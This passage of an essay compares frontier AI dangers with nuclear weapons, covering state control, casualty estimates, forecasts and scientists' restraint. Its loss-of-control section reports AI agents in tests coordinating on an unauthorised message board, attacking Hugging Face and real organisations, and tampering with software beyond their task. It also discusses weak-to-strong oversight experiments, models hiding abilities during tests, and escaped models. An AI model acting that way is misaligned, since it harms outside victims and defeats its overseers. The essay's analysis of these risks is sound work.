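In Washington, the group that organised the September letter has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Congress may be more open to such ideas after November's elections. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, estimates that the Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate and 250 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

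Wiblin doubts that a strong general law could get that many, but he sees signs of enough support for compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". Incident reports seem the most likely first step because they cost companies little and Clayton's group is already considering them.

### China's arrangements

The objection that firms build AI while states built the bomb is weaker in China. Companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are private, but since August 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The agency said it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. It can refuse registration, which gives it control over public launches. The standard developers use to prepare for the assessment deals largely with political and other forbidden content, so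 the reasons for this control are rather different from those for nuclear control. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public.

The Chinese state also owns small parts of the industry. Government-backed funds hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and such stakes can come with a board seat. Several city governments have invested in Z.ai. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist national intelligence work. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

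China's armed forces also buy from private companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, and found that many young private firms had won contracts, as had the big state-owned defence groups. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but offered no public proof.

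Much less is known about the questions that matter most for the nuclear comparison. There is little public evidence on whether Chinese security agencies test models for dangerous abilities before release, hold copies of unreleased weights or help guard them. It is also unclear whether the Chinese government has ever stopped a developer from publishing weights because a model was too capable. Chinese developers still publish strong models for anyone to download, so if the state can prevent this, it has rarely done so.

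### Which rung

The US federal government is a security partner to the country's leading AI developers. It buys their models, tests them before release and has worked with them on nuclear secrets, but it cannot require them to do any of this. Legal supervision comes instead from civilian authorities in California and from the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

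No Western government owns a leading developer. The nearest American precedent is the roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel that the Trump administration took in August 2025. Some states do hold shares in leading developers, including Abu Dhabi, whose fund MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The developers also sell to customers all over the world. Under the 1946 Act, it would have been a crime for anyone to sell plutonium that way.

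The critics are therefore right that the government does not own frontier AI, and nearly right that it does not control it, but they are wrong if they mean that security agencies have left AI to the market. In January 2024 the leading developer still banned military use, and by the end of 2026 an intelligence chief was coordinating American policy on AI. Government involvement has not grown steadily, since Trump dropped Biden's reporting rule and then made his own review voluntary. The nuclear precedent also does not imply that the government will own AI next. It came to own the nuclear weapons industry partly because nobody else would pay for it, and that reason does not apply to AI.

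The best test of whether the government has gained more control over AI developers is what happens when one refuses to cooperate. If a developer can skip the NSA's tests or miss the accord's deadlines and suffer only bad publicity, the government is still a partner. It would become a supervisor if it could fine developers for failing to report incidents, or inspect them without their consent. It would become a controller if it ordered a developer to withhold a model and the courts upheld the order. Congress could create that power, but a president might also try to claim it under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth's officials threatened to do in February.

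## How much harm each could do

Any court ruling on an order to withhold a model would ask how much harm the model could do. People who answer "as much as a nuclear weapon" may mean the number of people it could kill in the worst case, the probability of a disaster, or how fast one would unfold. Some mean that the way AI could kill people is as well established as the way a bomb does. Others are thinking about whether a person has to decide to cause the harm.

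These five quantities can vary independently. A large asteroid could kill more people than any war, but the chance of one hitting Earth this century is tiny. Road accidents are certain to kill more than a million people this year, but the deaths are spread over many separate crashes, and hardly any are intended. Frontier AI could likewise be worse than nuclear weapons on one measure and much milder on another.

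### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and today's arsenals

RERF's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program*, from a Japanese-American foundation that studies the survivors, estimates that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima within two to four months of the bombing. Its estimate for Nagasaki is 60,000 to 80,000, which brings the total to between 150,000 and 246,000. Nobody knows the exact number, because the bombs destroyed military personnel records and killed whole families, leaving no one to report the deaths, and because the cities held unknown numbers of forced labourers.

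Later deaths from radiation were far fewer. RERF thinks radiation may have caused about 1,900 cancers among survivors by 2000.

The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. States had deployed 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly and states are deploying new ones faster.

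### Famine after a nuclear war

The highest estimates of deaths from nuclear war depend on nuclear winter. As *Public health and nuclear winter* explains, burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke would stay there for years, spread around the world and block sunlight, so the ground would cool and crops would fail.

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated how many people might starve after a nuclear war. For each of six assumed amounts of soot, they used a climate model to estimate changes in temperature, sunlight and rain, then used crop and fishery models to estimate the food available in each country. Finally, they calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 calories a day and assumed everyone else would starve by the end of the second year.

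| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (million) | Without food after two years (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which warheads also hit China. In that war, crop production is about 90% lower after three to four years, and famine kills nearly 15 times as many people as the explosions. The famine kills four-fifths of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used population and food figures for 2010.

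These numbers depend heavily on assumptions about how survivors use and share food. Xia and colleagues assume in the table that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they now feed to livestock. On those assumptions, 2.5 billion people starve after a war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. The same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops they now grow for animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, though nobody should expect such cooperation after a nuclear war.

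The study also leaves out emergency foods such as seaweed and protein from bioreactors. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could live on such foods in the 150-million-tonne case. It warns that nobody has data from a real nuclear winter, so all such work relies on climate models.

Some of the wars in the table also look too big. Analysts think India and Pakistan have fewer than 400 warheads between them, and neither country has tested a weapon as powerful as 100 kilotons. The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, about 45% of the world's military stockpiles. That is close to half, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers the use of half an arsenal more likely than the use of all of it. But the largest scenario it proposes for future studies has only 2,000 warheads.

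The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, who predicted less soot and a milder outcome. Critics replied that Reisner's team had modelled a fairly sparse suburb with little to burn.

Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, which would make less sense if a successful first strike also starved the attacker. That is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much soot a burning city produces.

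The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the studies. It found that nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain, and that a blast can either put out flames or leave rubble that later burns. Every step from the choice of targets to the food supply adds uncertainty. Congress left radioactive fallout outside the study's scope, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls this omission a major limitation. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

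A famine that kills billions is a serious possibility after a nuclear war, but not an established consequence. The evidence for direct deaths is much firmer, and they could number in the hundreds of millions even without any cooling of the climate. *Extinction of the human species* says nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

### Biological weapons

For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues single out bioterrorism, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control.

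To start a pandemic deliberately, an attacker has to choose or design a pathogen, obtain it, grow it, keep it infectious and release it where it will spread faster than health authorities can respond. An AI model can give advice and help design the pathogen, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. The attack apparently harmed nobody, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain.

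The only randomised laboratory trial of novices suggests that AI gave them little practical help in 2025. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial that summer and published the results in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, who had little experience, used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models to attempt tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

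The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was therefore too small to rule out either a substantial benefit or a small handicap.

Tests of planning have had more worrying results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus. Both results can be right, because someone with a good plan can still contaminate the cells.

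Newer models may help skilled people more than novices. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though it was also admitting to a danger that could cost it sales.

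No trial like Active Site's appears to be public for 2026 models. A single experiment with novices is also weak evidence about trained biologists or state laboratories. The size of the worst case is just as uncertain. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, and nobody has shown how much worse a designed pathogen could be.

### Attacks on infrastructure

An attacker who wants to shut down a power grid or water system must find a flaw in its software, get in, and move from the office network to the computers that run the machinery. Then he has to understand the machinery well enough to damage it, and stop engineers from restoring service by hand. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but operators restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers themselves.

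AI has improved most at the first two steps. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and the first time one of its models had received that rating. A model qualifies if it could, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had for the first time treated a new model as "High", the level below.

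Open-weight models are not far behind, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first, but power companies and hospitals often run old equipment they cannot easily update.

None of these results measures physical damage. A model that can break into a computer may still have little information about a particular turbine, and a public test on a working power station would be reckless. Deaths would depend mostly on how long an outage lasted. A few hours without power kill few people, while a national failure lasting months could kill very large numbers through thirst, disease and hunger. Whether any attack could cause a failure that long is still speculative.

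### Loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways of losing control of AI. People could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Somebody could deliberately release an AI agent to survive and spread by itself. Or AI systems could take over AI research and improve so quickly that their developers no longer understood them.

For any of these to become a catastrophe, a system would have to pursue something its operators did not want and act outside the limits they had set. It would then have to avoid correction, obtain enough computers or money to keep going, and have some means of doing enormous harm. The incidents of summer 2026 are evidence for the early steps.

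In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies later paused some of their work.

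These agents were in tests where their task was to attack something, and they pursued that goal through means nobody had approved. Because the goal was assigned, their behaviour is not evidence of hostility towards people. But researchers have long worried about this kind of behaviour, and here it had real victims outside the laboratory.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a simulation that tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The comparison covers two models from one developer, so it doesn't establish that more capable models generally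 behave worse.

There is much less evidence for the later steps. The companies contained the agents in these incidents, and no public report describes a model that kept running for long against its developer's efforts to stop it. An escaped model would also need somewhere to run and some way to hurt people on a large scale. The most obvious ways are biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so the gaps in the evidence for those threats apply here too.

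### Who has to decide

| Danger | Worst case | Speed | What people have observed | Does someone have to choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Hundreds of millions dead | Minutes to days | Two destroyed cities | Yes, though perhaps because of a false alarm |
| Nuclear winter | About 5 billion dead | Months to years | Cooling after volcanic eruptions, and wildfire smoke in the stratosphere | Someone has to start the war, but need not intend the famine |
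| Pandemic made with AI's help | No agreed figure | Weeks to years | Natural pandemics, and modest help from AI in one trial | Yes |
| AI attack on infrastructure | No agreed figure | Hours to months | Short blackouts caused by human hackers, and AI break-ins during tests | Usually |
| Loss of control | Human extinction, in the worst accounts | Unknown | Break-outs that developers contained | No |

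The last column matters because the fear of retaliation that restrains nuclear governments can restrain only human decision-makers. A terrorist group with no territory has much less to fear, and an out-of-control AI system may have no reason to care about it.

Human judgement has also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided correctly that it was a false alarm.

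Kimball fears that armed forces will weaken this protection by using AI in nuclear command. Faster systems leave commanders less time, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own. He also warns that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by attacking nuclear sites, and says India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025. SIPRI says only that India attacked bases that probably had nuclear roles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not itself start a nuclear war anytime soon, but makes people more likely to start one.

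AI could also make it easier to find the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals the location of nuclear submarines. A government that expected to lose its submarines might fire first. The AI catastrophe in such cases would be a nuclear war, so adding the two risks together would count the same deaths twice.

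### What forecasters expect

The best direct comparison of the two risks comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and the rest were experts, mostly on the risks in question. Participants wrote down estimates, argued in teams and then revised their numbers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000.

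| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, while the experts thought AI was more likely to.

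The nuclear figures are lower than some other estimates imply. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on toxins in maple leaves as an emergency food, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war between 2027 and 2100 would be 52% (1 − 0.99⁷⁴).

Part of the difference may come from the definition of a catastrophe. The 360 million direct deaths in Xia's largest war scenario would be less than 5% of today's population, so a full-scale war might not count as a catastrophe unless famine or social collapse followed. A forecaster who doubts nuclear winter can give a low probability of catastrophe without believing war is unlikely.

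The institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance, and the median expert 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters' low estimates of AI risk deserve less weight when they rested partly on an expectation of slow progress, although forecasters can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is.

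No full rerun of the tournament appears to be public, and newer studies cover one risk at a time. In a 2025 study by the same institute, 46 biology and biosecurity experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They put it at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025. The experts estimated that compulsory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

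### The fear that a bomb would burn the air

Physicists once faced a possible catastrophe that nobody could safely test for. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to discuss bomb design, and Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made it hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world.

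Hans Bethe soon found it extremely unlikely that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but Oppenheimer took the possibility seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who led the research. According to a 1959 interview, Compton said they would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy nitrogen fusion would produce with the energy hot air would lose as radiation. If losses exceed gains, a hot patch of air cools and the reaction dies out. Both processes depend on collisions between particles, so doubling the air's density quadruples both rates, and their ratio depends mainly on temperature.

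They calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor, across a wide range of temperatures. Where they didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed a very high figure. Even then the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it got that low only at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any planned bomb could make the air. They found a further margin of safety in the energy that electrons lose to light.

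They reached their conclusion without needing to know how a particular bomb worked or what its owners intended. They still asked for more research because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

That caution was sensible because a calculation like this protects people only if it includes every reaction that matters. In 1954 the American designers of a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo missed one. They expected the bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing. Fallout from the test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

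### What a similar bound on AI would need

To do the same for loss of control, researchers would need to identify a quantity that has to grow before a catastrophe can happen, and another that limits its growth. They would have to show that this limit holds however capable the AI becomes, even with pessimistic values for everything uncertain. AI research has nothing close to the physics of radiation, which Konopinski and his colleagues used to rule out a runaway reaction at any temperature.

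In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how often the supervisor succeeded. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means the stronger side should score about ten times as much as the weaker. At a 400-point gap, the best methods of supervision worked 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in games about deception, strategy and hidden flaws in code.

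Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful system. The experiment is a useful start, but it measures success in artificial games and doesn't establish an upper limit on the danger. A capable system might also use a strategy that the games did not include, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb neglected a lithium reaction that made the explosion much larger than they predicted.

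More limited bounds on the harm are possible. If a model cannot complete an essential step towards a weapon even with expert help, it probably cannot provide the whole weapon. This holds only for that model and the tools available at the time, and a model might hide its abilities during a test. An escaped model would need chips, which could limit how many copies run at once, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner, so that limit is very loose for now.

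### More like nuclear winter?

CISAC's essay argues that an all-or-nothing comparison with thermonuclear attack misrepresents how AI does harm. It predicts that disruption will spread through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways, as the effects of a nuclear winter would. It says this is already happening, with AI-generated disinformation creating distrust, social media algorithms increasing polarisation, and fake media weakening democratic debate. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking produced some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

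The comparison with nuclear winter fits several AI dangers well. A pandemic or a long power failure would kill mostly by disabling hospitals, supply chains and governments, as a nuclear winter would kill by ruining harvests. The essay gives a good reason to prepare for recovery as well as prevention.

But nuclear winter is a poor comparison for anyone who wants to make AI sound less dangerous than a nuclear attack. In the largest war Xia models, famine kills far more people than the bombs do. Nuclear winter also begins with a sudden and unmistakable event, whereas distrust and polarisation build up over years and have many causes besides AI. No one has credibly explained how today's disinformation could lead to billions of deaths.

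### Whether AI catastrophe is only conjecture

Sceptics go further and say that the case for AI catastrophe is mostly guesswork. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster needs either past cases to count or a well-tested theory to calculate from. Insurers have records of millions of car crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction caused by AI has neither past cases nor such a theory, so they consider the published percentages personal opinions expressed as numbers.

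Their criticism of the percentages is convincing. Two groups of careful people discussed the same evidence for months in 2022 and their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight, so it would be wrong to treat the experts' 3% as a measurement.

The lack of past cases is no more reason to estimate the risk from frontier AI as low than as high. Nuclear winter has never happened either, yet governments fund research on it. In 1942, the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was pure conjecture, and physicists were right to investigate it before the first test.

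A sceptic can fairly answer that the physicists could settle their question with a calculation, and that scientists have observed parts of nuclear winter. Volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet and ruined harvests, and smoke from wildfires in Canada and Australia has risen into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, there was much less evidence of this kind for AI catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 added some, because agents acted outside their limits and reached real systems. But those incidents are not evidence that an AI system could resist being shut down and then kill on a large scale.

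Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks people can govern most uses of AI with familiar tools, but that its rare worst outcomes, like those of nuclear technology, would be global and irreversible. He proposes watching for signs that AI is departing from the usual course of new technologies, such as systems that substantially improve their own training without human oversight, or harm that grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. Measuring the growth of harm would require a consistent count of incidents, but the United States has no national requirement to report them.

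## Scientists' warnings and voluntary restraint

Without mandatory incident reports, the public learns about many of the dangers of frontier AI from the people who build it. Physicists similarly gave some of the earliest warnings about the atomic bomb, and defenders of the nuclear comparison often treat AI researchers as the successors to those physicists.

Some of the physicists warned politicians, some kept results secret, a few refused to work on the bomb, and some proposed that rival states hold back together. A warning just needs someone to listen, but secrecy works only if everyone with the same result keeps quiet, and a refusal changes little if somebody else takes the job. Getting rivals to slow down together is the hardest, because each has to believe that the others are slowing too.

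### Keeping results out of the journals

Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, years before anyone knew how to produce one. Katja Grace studied his efforts in research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and it did neither.

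In February 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Szilard wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. He asked the French to withhold any evidence that fission releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Joliot-Curie's team published such evidence in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results at Columbia University and asked an American journal to delay their papers while colleagues tried to persuade the French. Joliot-Curie answered in April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because related American work had already reached the press.

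On 22 April his team published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. Two days later, the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German War Ministry about nuclear explosives. Grace concludes that the French paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes.

A second attempt at voluntary secrecy, in 1940, was more successful. American journals sent papers on uranium to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit, and authors agreed to delay publication. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper on how uranium-238 could yield a new fissile element, and it appeared only in 1946. Fermi's group withheld its finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead.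 Historians disagree about how much the secrecy about graphite mattered, since another German physicist had noticed the problem with impurities.

Grace thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz reports Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. Secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

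AI companies also keep their weights and many of their methods secret, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the secrecy protects their income. Physicists who withheld papers, by contrast, gave up credit for their work.

Delaying a model that customers would pay for is a closer match. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sharply critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

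Some delays that year were not voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

### Refusing to take part

Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team at Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, accepted one because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 he heard that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he left on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. He later said that security officers had suspected him of spying and that he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

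AI researchers who leave their companies can usually say why in public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.

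In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream.

Departures like these have probably affected public debate more than Rotblat's did at the time, but they have not obviously done more to slow development. A researcher who leaves one developer can join another. Jan Leike, for example, resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic.

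### What the physicists asked for

In the best-known nuclear warning, Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about a possible German bomb and urged the government to speed up work by helping to fund experiments and securing uranium. According to MIRI, the resulting uranium committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. But the letter shows that a scientist can sincerely fear a technology and still want to build it first.

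Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, asked the Allied leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope that they could agree on international control. His meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly, but Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when they met in August. In September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians.

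In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make nuclear weapons harder to control later, and that the American monopoly would last only a few years. Four scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

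Szilard then drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had refused detailed, published surrender terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy people signed the 17 July version. Groves's office kept it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman probably never saw it.

### What AI insiders ask for

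In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support it. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no restrictions. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. It has more than 50,000 signatories, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

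"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, was signed mostly by employees of the leading AI developers. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list that day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. The named ones included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

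The letter says that developers may soon automate AI research and that their models could then improve too quickly for anyone to understand or control. It asks the American government to back an international project to create the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of this work. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In that respect it resembles Bohr's appeals more than Szilard's petition, since Bohr also wanted governments to prepare for a danger before it arrived.

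The modest request helped the letter attract support, including endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi approves of asking for less to gain wider support, but reports an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares compares AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2 to 20% chance of disaster and others more than 90%. He says anyone would close such a bridge immediately, so saying only that a good outcome is "not guaranteed" is too mild.

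Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks the 2023 pause proposal made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. But he argues that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the danger.

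His plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Musk endorsed the idea too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

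Amodei needed the agreement of the American and Chinese governments and persuaded neither. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Alberto reports that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Soviet leaders had suspected the Baruch Plan of the same aim, and Amodei made the suspicion more plausible by asking for tighter export controls on chips alongside cooperation.

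### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Nuclear scientists' clearest attempt to stop a weapon before it was built came in October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. All eight members present advised against it.

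Six of the committee's members thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop one. They thought it could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test, and the United States could retaliate against a violation with the atomic bombs it already had. The committee also recommended making more fission weapons, so the armed forces would still have had a nuclear arsenal.

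Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage device three years later. Restraint might have failed anyway. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. In 1954, a security board held Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him, and he lost his clearance.

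The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did later agree to slow down. They stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, and none of them tested again for nearly three years. They could detect each other's large explosions from far away, and they already had enough weapons to deter an attack. But the Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed testing in September 1961, and the instruments that could detect a test had given little warning.

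### The pauses of 2026

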